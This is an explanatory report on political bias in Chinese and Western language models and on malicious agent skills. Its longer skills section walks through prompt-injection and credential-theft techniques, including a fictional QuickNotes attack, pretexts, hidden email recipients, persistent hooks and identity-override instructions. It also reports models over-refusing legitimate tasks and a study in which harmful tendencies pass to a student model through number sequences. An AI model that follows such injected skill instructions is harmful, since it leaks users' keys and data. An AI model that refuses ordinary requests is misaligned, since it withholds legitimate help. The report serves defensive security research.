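The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* that December and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* also appeared in 2026.

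| Models | Political content | Security |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as US models | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions; with a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | Not reported |
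| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Not reported | No publicly known attack hijacked it; it refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit |

CAISI changed its set of political questions between the first two evaluations, so their scores are not comparable. The security results are a poor basis for generalising about Chinese models, because R1-0528 was easy to hijack but GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's attacks better than the other open-weight models in the test, though not as well as the closed American ones.

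That last comparison partly reflects filters that the hosts added. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their makers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with nothing added. This matches how a company might host GLM-5.2 itself, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' weights. CAISI warns that the makers' own APIs could give different results.

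In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of open models, calls the 2025 report a political hit piece. He reasonably objects that CAISI used private tests that outsiders can't check and never looked for American bias in American models. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since it included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, among the four American models.

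The government's own words give some support to his charge about motive. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American AI dominating. Such a motive could affect which questions the center asks and which answers it publishes, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

CAISI may since have become less willing to publish findings on censorship. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, cites reports that the center has stopped releasing them and asks whether it will test future models for censorship. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the center's new name, still lists "malign foreign influence" among the things the center evaluates.

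### How much the language and the model matter

Some tests of Chinese models have not found the gap between Chinese and English seen in Kimi K2 Thinking. NewsGuard tried ten pro-China falsehoods on five Chinese models in 2025 and found nearly identical behaviour in English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports the same for DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Different models and questions could explain the disagreement, as could filters if the testers used the companies' own chatbots. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, says that CAISI has found deepening alignment with the CCP in every new Chinese model and across languages. This appears to conflict with CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

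The choice of model matters at least as much. A study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* put more than 100 questions about Chinese state policy to several chatbots. According to Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*, DeepSeek gave inaccurate answers 22% of the time, while two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, did so 8% of the time. No foreign model exceeded 10%, so BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the foreign models. However, the Chinese models refused questions more often.

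The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. Aleph Alpha competes with these companies, and what counts as balanced is a matter of judgement. Ozerov acknowledges this problem with his own scale, which counts an answer as leaning towards China if it describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. Even on Chinese human rights, he found models that didn't follow the official line, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered that China violates them.

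### Slant in American and European models

American models have political slants too, including some that favour Beijing. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which tested two Claude models and two OpenAI systems. They rarely produced pro-Beijing talking points when asked in English, but their answers were much more likely to match the Chinese government's position when the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese. Neither company has an obvious reason to want this result. The likely cause is training data, because state-run outlets produce a large share of the Chinese text on the web.

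The same newsletter reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The study found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all less willing to criticise authoritarian governments than democratic ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand, citing safety. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, thinks one cause is a precaution meant to protect users in countries where criticising a head of state can lead to prison. If so, the precaution came from post-training or a filter. Anthropic says its newer models refuse without good reason less often.

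On domestic politics, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) tested 24 chat models, including some from the French company Mistral, on 11 political questionnaires. Most scored left of centre. Base models, which had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, scored close to the centre. This suggests that the leftward lean comes from post-training, but the base models' answers were often incoherent, so the comparison is weak. Questionnaires are also a doubtful way to measure political bias. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models answered differently when free to reply in their own words than when forced to pick an option.

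Bias against groups of people can do more direct harm. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on real CVs and had three open models rank them for jobs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons. The models came from three different American companies, but all were fine-tuned from the same French base model, Mistral-7B. The study doesn't establish whether the bias came from the base model.

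### Removing censorship by further training

If bias is in the weights, further training might remove it. Perplexity, an American search company, tried this on DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. According to its announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776*, experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company collected 40,000 prompts on those topics and trained the model on factual answers to them. On Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the resulting model, R1 1776, answered freely and reasoned about as well as the original.

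Later tests found that quantization could undo this change. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision the model stayed uncensored, but a quantized copy again refused questions and gave answers in line with the CCP. This may be because quantization rounds the weights. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and the quantized copy stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. A buyer who picks R1 1776 for its openness should therefore test the exact copy that the host is running.

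A cheaper method, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads to a refusal. This stops the model from refusing, but has no direct effect on what it says instead. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project report that DeepSeek models treated this way still gave answers that steered readers towards official positions. They tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of such guidance. Complete freedom from guidance is a strict standard, and a Swedish state agency that works against foreign propaganda paid for the study. Still, a test that counts only refusals will miss answers that steer the reader.

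Distillation doesn't always pass censorship on. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT sells distilled models, although it says these don't use Chinese ones.

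CrowdStrike found the reverse with an older pair of models. A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often had more extreme biases than R1. The content of the training answers may account for some of the difference. A model trained on DeepSeek's replies to political questions will probably pick up their political bias, while one trained mainly on its financial calculations may not.

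### Traits that pass through unrelated data

However, removing political content from the training answers is not always enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. In another experiment, a tendency to give harmful answers passed through numbers in the same way.

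The effect mostly depended on the two models starting from the same weights. When the researchers used teachers and students from different families, the trait generally didn't transfer. A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J a grid of numbers that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by

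δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, learning to imitate the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. A student that started from other weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The experiments used simple traits and students that learned from one teacher, so they don't establish how often this happens in commercial training. But they give buyers another reason to ask which base model a product was built on. If CTGT's student started from a model unrelated to DeepSeek, hidden transfer of this kind was already unlikely, and CTGT's result may not hold for a company that distils one DeepSeek model into another.

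### Ten employers and one model

A bias or error does more damage when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer uses screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If all ten use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all ten will reject the same 100 people.

| | One shared model | Ten independent screens |
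|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Applicants whom no employer wrongly rejects | 900 | About 349 |
| Applicants whom every employer wrongly rejects | 100 | Almost certainly none |

If ten employers use independent screens that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Each employer sees the same error rate whether the screens are independent or share a model, so none of them could discover by auditing its own results that the same people are being rejected everywhere.

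Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also hurt the employers. In their model, firms that all switch to a more accurate algorithm can end up with worse hires overall than if each had kept its own less accurate method. A second firm that chooses from the same ranking as the first repeats the first firm's mistakes, some of which it might have avoided by judging the candidates separately.

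Real screens fall somewhere between the two columns, because human recruiters share prejudices and a single model may rate the same person differently for different jobs. Even a small overlap in errors matters. If every model wrongly rejects the same 2% of applicants because of some unusual feature in their CVs, 20 of the 1,000 will get no offers, however independent the other errors are.

Models bought from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated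 errors even when they came from different companies. An employer that wants a second opinion on a rejected applicant therefore needs to know what the second model was built from. The three CV-ranking models that Wilson and Caliskan tested would have looked like three separate opinions, but all were built from Mistral-7B.

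## How a malicious skill works and how skills disclose sensitive information

A skill, unlike a model's weights, is something anyone can read before using it, but a malicious skill can contain nearly the same sentences as a careless one. An agent may follow either while it has full access to its user's files and passwords.

### What is in a skill and when the agent loads it

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of metadata, including the skill's name and a description of when to use it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents load the metadata, the instructions and any scripts in three stages, so a user can install thousands of skills without filling up the prompt.

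| When | What the agent loads | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A session starts | The metadata | Pose as a trusted tool, match requests the skill has no reason to handle, or ask for broad permissions |
| A request matches the description | The instructions | Inject prompts that redirect the agent |
| The instructions call for a script | The script | Run any code the harness allows |

Because the harness adds a script's output to the conversation, a script that prints a password gives it to the model.

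Some skills also include an installer. Harnesses such as Claude Code don't run it automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md each time it uses the skill and may run any setup commands it finds there. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched all of ClawHub for risky setup steps, such as downloading a script and running it without reading it. They estimate that about 40 skills had such a step in an installer and about 910 had one in SKILL.md, so a reviewer who checked only the installers would miss most of them.

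### Attacks in code, in prose, and in both

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo and colleagues classify malicious skills by where the harmful part is. In code injection, it is in a script or a block of code. For example, the "math-calculator" skill gives an attacker a command prompt on the victim's machine. In prompt injection, the harmful part is in the instructions, and the agent does the damage by following them.

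A mixed attack splits the harmful action between a skill's instructions and its script. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to download and save a settings file, while the script uploads a backup to the address in that file. The theft happens only when the agent does both, so a reviewer who reads either part alone sees only a normal setup step or a backup tool with a configurable destination.

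Guo and colleagues list 15 harmful behaviours. Nine affect the computer, such as stealing credentials, installing malware or encrypting files for ransom, and attackers can carry them out through code, prose or a mixture. The other six affect the agent, for example by giving it a new identity, replacing its goal or making it reveal its system prompt, and only prompt injection can produce them. The researchers also distinguish four ways to hide harmful code, three ways to hide harmful prose and three ways to divide a mixed attack, which gives 9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 combinations of behaviour and method.

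Researchers had a language model write malicious skills for every combination and ran each skill with a real coding agent in an isolated environment. The intended behaviour appeared in 94.5% of code injections, 91.9% of mixed attacks and 75.8% of prompt injections. Prompt injections succeeded 89.7% of the time when the whole skill was built around the harmful instruction, but only 62.5% when the instruction was in comments or invisible characters.

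The figures for prompt injection overstate how often such a skill would succeed against a user. The researchers were building a test set for scanners, so they counted a skill as working even if the agent noticed the injection and refused to follow it.

### How a note-taking skill could steal a key

Suppose a developer installs QuickNotes, a fictional skill that turns meeting notes into summaries. Its author wants the developer's API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to paid services.

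The agent first has to select the skill. QuickNotes has a broad description that covers notes, meetings and documents, so it matches when the developer asks the agent to tidy up that morning's notes. QuickNotes also has to write good summaries, or the developer will delete it. An attacker can get a working skill by copying one. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact clone of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file.

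QuickNotes then needs access to the keys. Developers often keep them in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program. A script running under the developer's account can usually read both. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a "consent gap" between what users think they are approving and what a skill can do. Unless the harness uses a sandbox, a user who approves a note-taking skill may also be letting it read other files and open network connections without asking again.

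If the author relies on the agent to read the keys, the instructions need a pretext. An agent might refuse an order to collect passwords but comply if told that QuickNotes has to load the account settings before it can synchronise notes. Guo and colleagues observed this approach in real malicious skills, which described reading credentials as "authentication setup" and collecting files as "context synchronization". If a script reads the keys instead, the pretext serves mainly to reassure anyone who reviews the skill.

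Pretexts can work on capable models. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests agents with phishing messages rather than skills, and every model tested leaked some credentials. When the task included an explicit request to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of cases. Without such a request, it leaked them in 1.8% of cases but wrongly refused 88.3% of legitimate tasks. Skills may be more persuasive than phishing messages because the user chose to install them.

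The skill must also get the key to the attacker. QuickNotes could send it to a web address labelled "analytics", as a real skill called Flow Nexus did with credentials it had gathered from the user's machine. If the harness blocks unfamiliar addresses, an attacker can use a service the user already allows. One email skill contained an instruction for the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of every message.

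Finally, the author has to keep the developer from noticing. The email skill instructed the agent not to ask permission or mention the extra recipient. Another skill, Slack Bridge, banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. But most attackers leave the harmful behaviour out of the documentation. Of the 157 malicious skills Liu and colleagues confirmed, 115 did things a reader could not have inferred from their descriptions, most often contacting undisclosed addresses. Only 15 had disguised code. The developer who uses QuickNotes gets a good summary and sees nothing unusual.

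### What users can lose

Credentials are the most immediately useful thing to steal. The malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' collection looked for passwords and for tokens that give access to services such as Anthropic and GitHub. A stolen GitHub token may let an attacker publish changes to the victim's software, which would spread the attack to everyone who uses that software. The owner can cancel the token, but only after learning of the theft.

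Leaked source code can't be revoked the way a password can, and a skill doesn't need unusual access to reach it, because a coding agent has to read the code it works on. A skill called Hooks Automation used hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically at set points, to send the results of the agent's actions to an outside server. Whenever the agent opened a source file, the attacker could receive its contents.

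Conversations can reveal even more, because they contain the user's questions and any documents and command output the agent has handled. *Agent Skills in the Wild* describes a code-review skill with hidden instructions to periodically send the conversation to an "analytics" address and to approve any code marked "security-exempt". Another skill, Plan Refine, sent all of the agent's requests for Claude through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt. The server also replaced Claude with a different model.

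System prompts are a less common target. A company's system prompt may contain internal rules or descriptions of private tools, and an attacker who knows its wording can write more convincing injections. But in an open-source harness such as Codex, much of the system prompt is already public. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published and labeled none of them as mainly a system-prompt leak, though one contained a script that rewrote the agent's prompt and told it to "harvest system prompts from other agents".

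### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues confirmed their 157 cases by running suspicious skills with fake credentials, observing their behaviour, and reviewing the results by hand. They labelled 632 "vulnerabilities", an average of 4.03 per skill. The term is misleading because it refers to attack techniques, such as collecting keys or hiding instructions, not accidental weaknesses.

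The paper describes two main types of malicious skill. The 110 data thieves download and run a script from elsewhere but don't try to override the agent's instructions. They often collect credentials and send them to a fixed address. The 16 agent hijackers override the agent's instructions but don't download a script. One of them, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, posed as a safety tool and declared its own rules "unbypassable". Eight other skills both downloaded a script and overrode the agent's instructions, and the remaining 23 did neither.

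One actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each skill copied a different brand, but all 85 contained the same 26 lines. In those lines, the actor assured users that the skill never transmitted their credentials, even though it installed software from the actor's server.

This actor's 85 skills may make the two types look more distinct than they are. At least 83 of them collected credentials and downloaded a script. Only eight skills in the whole collection combined a downloaded script with an override, so at least 75 of the 110 data thieves came from this actor.

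Liu and colleagues found that skills which downloaded a script were much less likely to contain an override. But if none of this actor's skills contained an override, and only those 83 of them downloaded a script, the pattern is much weaker in the remaining 72 skills. Of these, 8 of the 35 that downloaded a script also contained an override, compared with 16 of the 37 that didn't. That gap could be due to chance. Excluding this actor has less effect on the average number of techniques, which falls from 4.03 to about 3.6.

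The distinction is still useful for checking skills, because a program that monitors downloads and outgoing data could catch a data thief but miss a hijacker that only changes what the agent says.

### Skills that leak secrets by accident

Many skills expose secrets even though no attacker helped write them. A common cause is a debugging line that a developer adds to print a login token and check that it works, then forgets to remove. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the user's screen or in a log file, but in a skill it also goes to the model provider and any router on the way. Malicious text on a web page could also trick the agent into repeating the token.

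Sometimes a skill's instructions require the agent to handle a key. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a skill that tells the agent to check its account regularly with a command that contains the user's API key in plain text. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, cite this skill as an example of improper credential handling. They point out that it also tells the agent to fetch new versions of its instructions from Moltbook's website, so whoever controls the site can change what the skill tells the agent to do.

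Estimates of how common accidental leaks are depend heavily on what researchers count.

| Study | What it counts | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Unsafe handling of credentials, according to an automated scan of ClawHub | 7.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Credentials exposed through negligence, by any route | 437 of 17,022 (2.6%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Credentials exposed through printed output or logs | 352 of 17,022 (2.1%) |
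| Li and colleagues | Real secrets in printed output | 22 confirmed of 48,682, and about 125 more estimated (0.3% in total) |

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a random tenth of the skills on SkillsMP, another marketplace. They ran each suspicious skill with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with a malicious instruction planted in material the skill would read. Three researchers then reviewed the results. The team classed 437 skills as negligent and 83 as malicious.

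Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 leaked under attack but in no more than one of the three normal runs. This is a real weakness, but it may lie as much in the agent as in the skill. Without those cases, the rate of negligent skills falls from 2.6% to 1.2%. Chen and colleagues also say that 89.6% of the skills they classed as negligent or malicious leaked credentials during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their count of 237.

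Li and colleagues counted a leak only if the code printed the secret itself, not just its name or a masked version. They mostly read code instead of running it, so they could have missed secrets that appear only at runtime. They estimated 125 further cases from a sample of 100 that contained six leaks, so the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 260. The two teams also studied different marketplaces. Together, their results suggest that between 0.3% and 2% of skills print or log a secret. The 7.1% figure covers a wider range of insecure practices, including instructions that only put a key at risk.

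Some developers publish their own credentials. Chen and colleagues found passwords or keys written directly into 107 skills. About 72% of these cases showed signs that the developer had used an AI coding assistant. The researchers take this as evidence that assistants spread insecure habits, but they don't report how many safe skills showed the same signs. After the researchers reported the problem, developers removed credentials from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. The owner of a published key therefore has to cancel it as well as delete it.

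Skills can also send data to an outside company as part of their stated function. A transcription skill may have to upload a recording, and a calendar skill has to log in to the calendar service. Chen and colleagues classed 907 skills as harmless, and did not count their transfers as leaks, because the skills sent credentials only to documented destinations that their function required. But a company that has promised to keep its clients' recordings in-house could break that promise by using a transcription skill that works as documented.

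Such a skill can be hard to tell from a malicious one. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, lists "buy-anything" among 49 that are likely malicious because it collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. A shopping assistant might need to do much the same, so the important questions are where the card details go and whether the user approves each purchase.

### Why most vulnerable skills are not malicious

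*Agent Skills in the Wild* scanned 31,132 skills in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, which is the most widely cited figure about skill security. The paper counts anything that could cause harm as a vulnerability, whether or not the skill's author intended it. The figure therefore includes skills that steal passwords as well as skills that install the latest version of a package without pinning it.

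| Most serious pattern in the skill | Share of all skills | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 12.8% | Unpinned packages, more permissions than the skill needs |
| Medium severity | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address, using administrator rights |
| High severity | 5.2% | Collecting credentials, hidden instructions, disguised code |

About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, which usually come from carelessness. The researchers say the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but their manual review gives only limited support for this. They examined the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of malice in 23. The rest behaved dangerously but could have had an innocent explanation.

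The scan flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, because such tools search for passwords and probe systems as part of their work. When the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills, about two-thirds looked legitimate.

Several of the same researchers worked on the later study, which confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) were malicious. That is a minimum, since some malicious code may not have activated during the tests, but it is far below the 5.2% that the earlier scan flagged as likely malicious.

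Many vulnerable skills are hard to exploit. Li and colleagues found 1,555 skills that relied on a package version with a publicly known security flaw, but an agent's input could reach the faulty part of the package in only 47 of them (3%). Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but more dangerous. The team confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by an agent could run as a command. In an isolated environment, they tried to exploit 22 flaws in skills' own code and succeeded with 21.

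One of these skills, "vibe-reading", shows how an honest author can create a vulnerability. It sends extracts from an e-book to a language model, asks the model to write a short program that finds the chapters, and runs whatever the model returns. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book's text that makes the model add code to steal the reader's keys, and the skill would run that code as part of its normal operation.

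In practice, an attack may never reach the flaw in the skill. Li and colleagues gave an agent documents containing malicious text and had it use 200 of the skills their scan had flagged. The attacker's code ran with 48.5% of the skills, almost always because the agent had copied the text into a command line, where it ran before the skill started. It reached a flaw in the skill in only 5% of cases. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so current agents may be harder to fool.

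### Familiar malware and new targets

Most malicious skills deliver the same kinds of malware as malicious packages. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as the "google-workspace" skill did. The fake prerequisite then stole cryptocurrency or passwords, or took control of the machine. Because a skill runs while the agent is working on a task, a harmful step can look like part of that task.

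Using prose to deliver the malware is newer. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the attack techniques in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. Writing such a skill can take little more technical knowledge than writing a phishing email.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, report it in 91% of 76 confirmed malicious skills. Guo and colleagues report almost none in the 703 malicious skills they studied. Much of the difference probably comes from how they classify fake prerequisites. Guo and colleagues use "google-workspace" as an example of prompt injection, but they classify most skills that use the same trick as code injection.

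Guo and colleagues counted only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) as mainly attacking the agent rather than the computer. These attacks have no real equivalent in ordinary packages. One skill placed a "system override" above its normal instructions, told the agent to explain nothing, and limited it to running the skill's commands. Another described the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and used a script to change the agent's stated purpose to serving the attacker.

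A skill called "project-init" added a hook to Claude Code's settings that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never called the skill again. Because the hook is stored outside the skill's folder, deleting the skill would not remove it. The user would also have to check Claude Code's settings.

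## How many skills are malicious and how well scanners find them

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in 1,000 to nearly half. The low figures count skills that researchers manually confirmed as malicious, while the highest count every skill that an automated scanner flagged.

### The published counts

Researchers have studied ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, most closely. In early 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on the site. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 in ClawHub's historical repository, which includes skills since removed from the site. In Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984.

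Other studies scanned more than one registry. Liu and colleagues covered two, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) covered three, and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered seven. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected the verdicts of the marketplaces' own scanners.

| Source | Date | Skills examined | What counts | Result |
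|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Early 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious, in Koi's judgement | 341 (11.9%) |
| Antiy | By May 2026 | ClawHub's historical repository | Malicious uploads from a coordinated campaign | 1,184 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 on skills.rest and SkillsMP | Harmful in a test run, then confirmed by hand | 157 (0.16%) |
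| Wang and colleagues | March 2026 | 150,108 on seven registries | Flagged by a scanner, then confirmed by hand | 400 of 620 flagged (0.27% of all) |
| Etteib and colleagues | By June 2026 | 134,934 on three registries | Flagged by a scanner, then confirmed by hand | 131 of 359 flagged (0.10% of all) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub | Marked suspicious by the marketplace | 46.8% |
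| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | Skills.sh | Marked suspicious by the marketplace | 23% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | SkillsDirectory | Marked suspicious by the marketplace | 6% |

The three large scans found fairly similar rates, between one and three malicious skills per 1,000. These are minimums, because each team reviewed only the skills its own tools had flagged.

### Why the counts disagree

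ClawHub grew so fast that any estimate of the malicious share soon went out of date. It listed 18,412 skills on 9 March, so Koi's 341 would have been less than 2% of the site by then, even if ClawHub had removed none of them. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco estimate from March that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but 800 is closer to 4% of the 9 March total, so Cisco probably used an older figure for the size of the site.

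Attackers also upload the same skill many times. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. Two accounts had published 569 (81%) of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted the skill again if an attacker republished it under another name. A count of distinct skills better reflects how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise, though a count of listings is a better guide to how often users will come across a malicious skill.

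Definitions make an even larger difference. Besides the 76 confirmed cases, Snyk reports that 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one issue it rates as critical and that 1,467 (36.8%) had an issue of any severity. The last group includes skills that merely read public web pages or have access to money, but a Snyk blog post put "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its headline, and Wang and colleagues repeat the claim. The figure of 76 is too low, because Snyk's team did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged. This may explain why it is so far below Koi's count for much the same site.

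Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a skill is malicious. Two researchers on Etteib's team examined 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms. The other 121, a third of the total, remained in dispute. The team reports 83% precision (the share of flags that were correct), but this excludes the disputed skills and the security tools. Confirmed malicious skills made up 36% of the 359.

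The share of skills that are malicious also differs between registries. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 on ClawHub (0.6%) but only 7 among 30,789 on Skills.sh (0.02%). Even within one registry, the measured rate depends on the date and the detection method. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 of 25,187 in January, while Wang's team confirmed 58 of 9,643 about two months later, a rate seven times as high. Attackers may have become more active, but Liu's method probably also missed more malicious skills.

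None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, so in early 2026 the average install was probably safer than the average listing. But Snyk warns that attackers can inflate download counts, and a later campaign on the same site relied on skills that had already gained many installs.

### ClawHavoc and the cloned skills on Skills.sh

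ClawHavoc was a campaign in early 2026 in which attackers uploaded large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub, disguised as useful add-ons. Koi counted 341 of these skills, Cisco 800 and Antiy 1,184, at different times and with different methods. About a third of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub (247 of 703) targeted cryptocurrency, and one account had published 78% of those.

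Eight of the 76 skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when it published its report on 5 February. Snyk also found an attacker who had used a program to generate skills and had published more than 40 that followed the same pattern.

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported that attackers on Skills.sh had cloned existing skills and made the copies malicious only after they had gained installs. The copies had 1.7 million installs in total. This figure counts installs rather than users, so a developer who installs five skills on two machines adds ten to it. It presumably also includes installs from before the copies became malicious.

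The way Skills.sh distributes skills makes such a change easy. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the site lists a skill once someone installs it with the site's command-line tool, which downloads the files directly from the author's GitHub repository. Whoever controls the repository therefore decides what the next user receives. ClawHub, by contrast, distributes its own copies.

An attacker may be able to take over an existing skill instead of writing or cloning one. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose account names anyone could have registered. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads, but the median for the affected skills on Skills.sh was 25. The researchers reserved the account names and told the marketplaces. Saraf and Balassiano found the same weakness in Hugging Face accounts. A scan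 at installation cannot detect later changes to a skill, but pinning keeps them out.

AIR tried the distribution route with a test skill in June 2026. By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents, though the number of people may be smaller because one person can run several agents.

### How scanners look for malicious skills

The simplest scanners use pattern rules. Liu and colleagues wrote 14, including one for code that reads environment variables and one for commands that download a script and run it immediately. Rules run quickly, need little compute, and give the same result every time. But an attacker can rewrite the code so that no rule matches, and many legitimate skills do the same things the rules look for. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, instead checks files with many antivirus engines, which are good at recognising known malware.

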